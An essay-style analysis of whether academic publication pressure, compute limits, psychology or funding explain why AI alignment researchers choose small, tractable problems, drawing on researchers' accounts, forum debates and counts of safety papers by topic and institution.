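The earlier example gives a rough idea of when researchers should choose more tractable problems. A hard problem took three years and was worth 30 ordinary papers to the field if solved, while three years of small problems were worth 2.1 on average. The hard problem is therefore better for the field if its chance of success is above 7%. The example assumed a 20% chance, so a filter that removes the people who try the hard problem does harm, but if the chance were 5%, the same filter would move them to more useful work.

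Odds this low can still justify some attempts if success is valuable enough. If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Their 60 years of work would otherwise have produced about 42 ordinary papers, so the attempt is worthwhile if a solution is worth more than about 65 such papers. Someone who thinks human survival depends on the answer will value it far more highly. But each of the 20 will probably fail, and a funder who judges them one at a time has a reason to drop them all.

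One commenter objected that people can also stay too long on a hard problem. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so many of them must be wrong, and someone who refuses to give up may spend years on an irrelevant question or a hopeless approach. The commenter guessed that this has done about as much damage as the preference for easy problems, and pointed to research programmes from around 2018 that have made little progress since. If so, selection for easy problems can't have been very strict, at least for researchers whose funders were willing to wait.

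Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, objected more broadly that most work in any field is weak and a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth accepted this but replied that in alignment even the most popular work is weak. Gao answered that the same had long been true of research on making AI more capable. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early large language model, and a paper by Kaplan and colleagues on how language models improve with scale went almost unnoticed when it came out, though both turned out to be very important.

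Gao's examples show that a field can reward the wrong work for years and still make fast progress. But GPT-2 came from OpenAI, a company that could keep building larger models without academics' approval. When the larger models worked, everyone could see it. A method for learning what a superhuman model knows may never get such a clear test, so a good idea that lost its supporters early would be less likely to regain them.

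Wentworth also agreed in the exchange that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long. Wentworth still considers about 90% of interpretability work poor, but thinks the selection pressures there are not too bad. Many interpretability experiments, including most tests of probes, are quick and easy to publish, so even Wentworth doesn't seem to think that quick results must mean a field is on the wrong track.

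## Whether academic incentives explain problem choice in alignment research

If academic incentives explain problem choice in alignment, people at universities should pick smaller problems than the same people would pick elsewhere. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The evidence is mostly researchers' accounts of their own and others' choices, plus a few counts of papers by topic. Much of it points to causes that also operate outside universities, such as discomfort with hard problems, deference to respected colleagues, a shortage of computing power, and funders who want results.

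### People who blame academia

A former student who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany writes that academics often ask first whether a project idea would make a publishable and popular paper, and only later whether it would make AI safer. In the former student's view, academics also hear less than company staff about which safety problems are urgent, so they may invent a problem, convince themselves that it matters and spend years on it. The writer adds that other organisations have similar pressures, and that the account is based partly on experience and partly on what other people said.

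A commenter whom others address as Simon made a similar charge under *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that argued for more alignment research in universities. Simon wrote that academics have to publish, so they concentrate on what they can do with current systems and "goodhart" on subproblems that don't take long to solve. To goodhart is to pursue a measure of success so hard that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. The post's author conceded that some of this would happen, but thought a little of it would be better than the existing situation, in which the field could hardly measure its progress. Another commenter, Lukas, worried that very watered-down problems would mislead people into thinking alignment is easy.

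Interviews in neighbouring fields partly support the idea that academic incentives shape problem choice. In *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), one researcher says that doctoral students who try to deploy a system with a partner organisation may spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper, while their classmates publish three a year. Another interviewee got this kind of work past reviewers by writing a methods paper and presenting the fieldwork as an application. Publication pressure may therefore sometimes change how researchers present a problem without changing which problem they work on.

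Academic incentives also differ between subfields. All three language researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) said reviewers expect comparisons with the best existing models, and one of them looked for small areas where those models do badly. Researchers in human-computer interaction, and in systems and privacy, did not report this expectation. The sample is very small, but it suggests that alignment students' incentives depend a good deal on which reviewers they write for.

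### Turner's reasons

Turner's doctorate went from a very large question to a series of conference papers. Turner's 2022 explanation hardly mentions publication requirements, although the change looks like a good example of academic narrowing.

Turner attributes the choice of problems partly to comfort. In 2019 Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, suggested that Turner put together a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner felt unready and decided it made more sense to keep reading papers, but later called this reasoning a rationalisation. Finishing new theorems also felt good, whether or not they were useful.

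Turner also blames deference and fear of criticism. When a respected researcher's comment seemed confusing, Turner assumed the fault was Turner's own. Turner also worried about upvotes and about someone on LessWrong harshly criticizing a post over a careless detail. This changed when Quintin Pope, another researcher, proposed a new theory of alignment. Earlier, Turner would have waited to promote it until every part was defensible. Instead, Turner gave it about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution and decided that this was worth the 95% chance of looking a little silly for promoting it.

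The critics Turner feared were largely on an online forum. The university does not seem to have dictated the topic either. Turner found a new supervisor to work on AI safety, despite the risk to funding, and would rather have been expelled than miss an internship at CHAI, an alignment research centre at Berkeley.

Still, people don't always know where their tastes come from. Conference reviewers also like well-defined problems and defensible claims, and Turner's list of achievements includes two NeurIPS spotlights, an honour for selected papers. A student could absorb reviewers' preferences and think of them as a personal taste for tidy problems. One writer with a background in academic bioengineering described people who said that project B mattered more than project A but put far more work into A, which was very publishable. A doctoral student in machine learning at Berkeley replied that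 people also fool themselves about projects because they find them interesting or have already spent years on them.

One reader thought Turner's social "mistakes" were mostly a normal part of learning to do research. When an expert's paper confuses a beginner, the beginner has usually misunderstood it, so it makes sense to defer at first and defer less with experience. If so, new researchers will be cautious wherever they work.

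### Carol and the blank wall

*The Field of AI Alignment* offers a psychological explanation alongside Wentworth's selection argument. In its example, a newcomer called Carol starts working on the problem of the diamond in the vault. She notices that undetectable tampering with the sensors would keep her from learning from her failures in the usual way, and wonders whether a solution could do without accurate sensors. Within seconds she realizes she has no idea where to begin and turns back to something easier.

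In Wentworth's account, this flinch comes before the reasons. Carol may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that the easy version is still useful progress, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the hard version. Most often she gives no reason, because the people around her treat her work as useful and she doesn't think about it further.

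Carol has no thesis committee. Wentworth mainly blames the student clubs that have brought people into the field, because they recruit fairly ordinary science undergraduates who don't know enough to start on the hard problems. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to see where to start when others don't. On this view, freeing Carol from the need to publish would do little for her, but she might benefit from several more years of technical study, which most people get at universities.

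There is a little evidence that people simplify hard problems even when no career is at stake. Wentworth mentions a workshop where participants tried to solve levels of Baba Is You, a puzzle game, in one go. They apparently kept introducing an assumption and insisting that the level was impossible without it. This account is second-hand, but it describes behaviour, whereas most of the argument is about what other people think.

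The flinching explanation is hard to test because it predicts that researchers will always find another reason for their choice, so someone with a good reason for working on an easy problem would look much the same as someone who had flinched. One commenter accepted that people may be hard to convince that their own work is useless, but was surprised that they would also resist valid arguments about every other kind of useless work. Christiano and colleagues made a Bayes-net assumption that resembles Carol's first excuse, but they made it openly and also wrote about sensor tampering at length. A simplifying assumption alone is therefore weak evidence of a flinch.

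### Computing power and access to models

Academics may also choose small problems because they can't afford the experiments that large ones need. In the discussion of the former doctoral student's essay, one person who had regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power called the shortage a medium-sized problem. Academics can often show that an idea works on a model with about seven billion parameters, but then someone with a larger budget has to like it enough to try it at scale. Academics also lack access to the internal workings of the most advanced closed models, so they can't run some probing experiments however much money they have.

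A researcher interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* said that reviewers sometimes asked why people hadn't used larger models, although academic budgets made this practically impossible. A student who expects that complaint has a reason to avoid questions about large models altogether, since they may lack the computing power to answer them and still need a paper that reviewers will accept.

Academic incentives and limited computing power are hard to separate as explanations for problem choice, because experiments that need little computing power also tend to be quick. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and benchmarks all have relatively low computing needs and can produce papers quickly. Theory offers a better test, since it needs hardly any computing power but may be slow and hard to publish. If computing power were the main constraint, academics should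 have moved into theory.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. It found 2,328 safety papers, of which 657 were on interpretability and only 27, or about 1%, were on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act. Agent foundations needs little computing power, so limited computing power can't fully explain which problems researchers choose. But the low count doesn't show that publication pressure explains the rest, because few people have the necessary mathematics, and many may doubt that such theory will help with language models.

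According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while interpretability and related work fell from 56% to about 33%. Research on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. The early percentages are unreliable, since 17.6% could be as few as 6 papers out of 34. *Whose Safety?* links the change to the arrival of large language models and chatbots. That explanation seems more plausible than a change in academic rules, since doctoral students needed papers in 2020 too. Rising expectations may have contributed, but new models that many people could experiment on probably mattered more.

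### The case for universities

*AI x-risk reduction*, a 2021 post by David Krueger, explains why Krueger chose a faculty job at Cambridge over industry. Krueger estimated that a professor could train about ten new researchers in five years, while someone at a company could train about three. Professors also have more job security and freedom to criticise technology companies. The job also suited Krueger, who disliked coding and having a boss, and had more ideas than one person could pursue.

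Krueger's argument was about influencing other people, not about professors choosing better problems. Krueger even wrote that all the technical research Krueger could imagine doing personally seemed likely to have a fairly marginal impact. The argument also depends on timing, because ten trainees are little help if the decisive work has to happen before they finish. A commenter who wrote an alignment newsletter expected good research to expand the field more than direct mentoring would, by giving other people more questions to work on.

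Others asked what a professor could contribute if important language research needs the largest models. One suggested that the professor's own papers might matter little and that most of the benefit would come from students who later joined company labs. Krueger thought academics could work with companies or ask governments for money, and was more optimistic than most people about toy problems. Krueger already had a faculty job when making this deliberate argument for small settings.

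*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, argues that a PhD is usually the best training for people who want to develop their own research agendas. The post mostly gives the views of Adam Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and founded the nonprofit FAR.AI. Testing an idea may take six months, but an experienced mentor can often judge quickly whether it is promising. A student who proposes an idea every week could hear about 26 such judgements in that time and learn the reasoning behind them. Students with a hands-off supervisor also get three to five years to work on almost anything, which Gleave considers enough for two or more ambitious and risky agendas.

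By contrast, managers at company labs often set the agenda, and many alignment nonprofits have settled on theirs before a new researcher arrives. Independent researchers have more freedom but usually lack a mentor. Gleave and colleagues concede that academic incentives have little to do with real-world impact, and that a PhD does little to teach students which results matter for safety. They also say that many students waste their freedom on low-risk, incremental work.

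Those students could be evidence for either side. If nobody forced them to do incremental work, perhaps they preferred it or couldn't think of anything better. But students who are free to choose a problem still need to find a job afterwards. The Berkeley student who replied to the bioengineer thought this was the real pressure. It is hard to get dismissed from a PhD, and students can choose the experts who judge their thesis, but they feel an unspoken pressure to publish and make a name for themselves.

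The same student thought people outside universities were under equal pressure, because companies may want flashy results and funders want publications or other signs of progress. This student also helped a fund assess grants, many of them for independent research, and spent at most a tenth as much time on each applicant as a supervisor would. A funder who sees only a final report can't easily tell whether a project failed because the idea was wrong or because the researcher carried it out badly. This is the hidden-effort problem from Gross and Bergstrom's model, and it may be worse for an independent researcher on a short grant than for a student who meets a supervisor every week.

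People also disagree about how much research academic reviewers exclude. One commenter had often heard that publishing in a certain area was impossible, but had rarely found this to be true. In their experience, unusual topics take more work to explain and justify, and reviewers respect papers that do this well. NeurIPS accepted both papers on power-seeking, which gives the claim some support. But the commenter also thought computer scientists were too dismissive of speculative work and gave too much credit to new algorithms compared with careful tests of existing systems. The extra work also takes time, which is a problem for a student with a deadline even if the paper is accepted.

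Researchers who leave academia can face a different set of rewards. After about a year as a professor, Krueger wrote that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum lacked established standards of rigour, so trends and personalities had too much influence on which research people valued. A commenter added that such forums reward people for announcing new research directions, inventing terminology, using impressive mathematics that yields no useful claim, and winning the approval of insiders. The commenter hoped that most people cared too much about the outcome to do this purely for their careers. Turner's worries about upvotes and status suggest that at least some researchers feel this pressure.

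Rigour has drawbacks too, but they are harder to see than the progress a rigorous field makes. As another commenter pointed out, nobody can list the ideas a field never had because it neglected speculative work. The commenter wondered about requiring rigour in only half of a researcher's publications, which would leave room for early ideas without abandoning standards.

### Comparing universities with companies

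*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison by type of institution. It covers 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by authors at five companies and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used an AI model to assign each paper to one of eight categories based on its title and abstract, and divided credit for each paper among institutions by fractional counting.

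Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias was much more prominent at universities. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and concern about existential risk.

These results show that universities and companies study different things, but they reveal little about how large the problems are. The alignment category includes work on making systems functional and helpful as well as on deception and power-seeking, so a small improvement to a chatbot's politeness would count the same as an attempt to find out what a superhuman model knows. The study also leaves out nonprofits, and it can't count research that companies don't publish, which may be a growing share of their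 work.

Better access to data may not be enough to make researchers study neglected problems. Companies have by far the best data on how people use their models, yet only 4% of their generative AI papers dealt with a group of high-risk subjects including medicine, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% at universities. A company may have good commercial reasons not to publish on the harms of its own products.

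The count of conference papers includes some nonprofits. The mentoring programme MATS led 48 safety papers, the Montreal research institute Mila led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. But most safety papers now come from people with no link to the organisations and funders that specialise in safety. The share with such a link fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Ordinary machine learning researchers may therefore have changed the mix of topics by joining the field, even if nobody already in it switched to an easier problem.

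*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts topics and organisations separately, but its data are public, so someone could combine them. The comparison would still cover only what people chose to send to three conferences. The count includes only nine papers on control (keeping a model safe even if it tries to get around its safeguards) and five on model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it). Both subjects suit experiments well. Researchers may publish on them elsewhere, or the classifier may have put their papers under other headings.

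Wider surveys of the literature miss some of the same work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) tried to include early ideas that are hard to describe, but acknowledges that it mostly captured problems people can already write a paper about. Any count of papers will overstate a field's interest in paper-sized problems.

It is also hard to say who belongs in which group. *What holds AI safety together?*, by social science doctoral students, maps the network of people who wrote 200 hand-picked safety papers. People who listed different affiliations on different papers made up less than 10% of this network, but more than 60% of the top quarter for connecting its otherwise separate parts. Most of them had moved mid-career. Fellows at programmes such as MATS may also list the university where they are studying, so a paper that began at a nonprofit can look academic.

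Even with perfect labels, comparing universities with other workplaces could mislead, because researchers choose where to work. Suppose 100 researchers prefer small problems, 100 prefer large ones, and none would change their preference in a different job. If 70 of the first group and 30 of the second choose universities, 70% of university researchers will work on small problems, compared with 30% elsewhere. Universities would not have changed anyone's choice of problem, despite the gap of 40 percentage points.

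Researchers' choice of workplace can also hide a real effect of publication pressure. If universities attract people who want freedom, 60% of their new researchers might prefer large problems, compared with 40% elsewhere. If publication pressure then made a third of those 60% switch to small problems, both groups would end up at 40%, and someone comparing them would wrongly conclude that the pressure had no effect. Following people who move between universities and other employers would be more informative, though some move because they have already changed their minds about what to study.

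Testing whether incentives explain problem choice would also require measuring what each paper leaves out. Navaie (2026) made a start on this in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* by checking ten alignment papers for a few features. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, nine discussed limitations in some depth, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie argues that the usual rewards for novelty and fast publication lead AI researchers to neglect rare but extreme risks. Ten papers and one coder can't establish that, and the results don't separate university papers from company papers. But the same checks on a larger sample from both would be better evidence about problem choice than topic labels are.

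Surveys haven't settled whether incentives explain problem choice. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally don't think the field is on track to solve alignment, and that many called for additional approaches. This suggests that they are unhappy with the field's current mix of work, but doesn't explain how the mix came about. In separate interviews with 97 AI researchers, nearly all of those who might have been interested in alignment said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific question or better incentives. The summary groups the last two reasons together, so it doesn't show how many wanted better incentives rather than a more specific question.

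### Students who need papers least

Some doctoral students don't want an academic job. The former student in Germany argues that AI companies and safety organisations care much less about degrees than about evidence that someone can do good work, and points out that the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. If the academic job market were the main reason students choose small problems, those who plan to work for these employers should choose larger problems than classmates who hope to become professors.

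The difference may be modest, because a paper is also a convenient way to demonstrate skill. The claim that candidates need ten good papers came with the remark that industry jobs are similar. These students may also be thinking of a different deadline, the arrival of human-level AI. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects it within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. That person has less reason to write papers, but also less reason to start a problem that takes three years.

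Researchers could test whether academic incentives shape problem choice by studying PhD students who accept a company job a year or more before they finish their degrees. These students suddenly have less need to publish, while their supervisor, skills and access to computers stay much the same. If they then moved to harder problems, and similar students still looking for academic jobs didn't, that would be fairly good evidence that the academic job market had been holding them back. If they kept running quick experiments, the more likely explanations would be comfort, limited computing power or a lack of better ideas.
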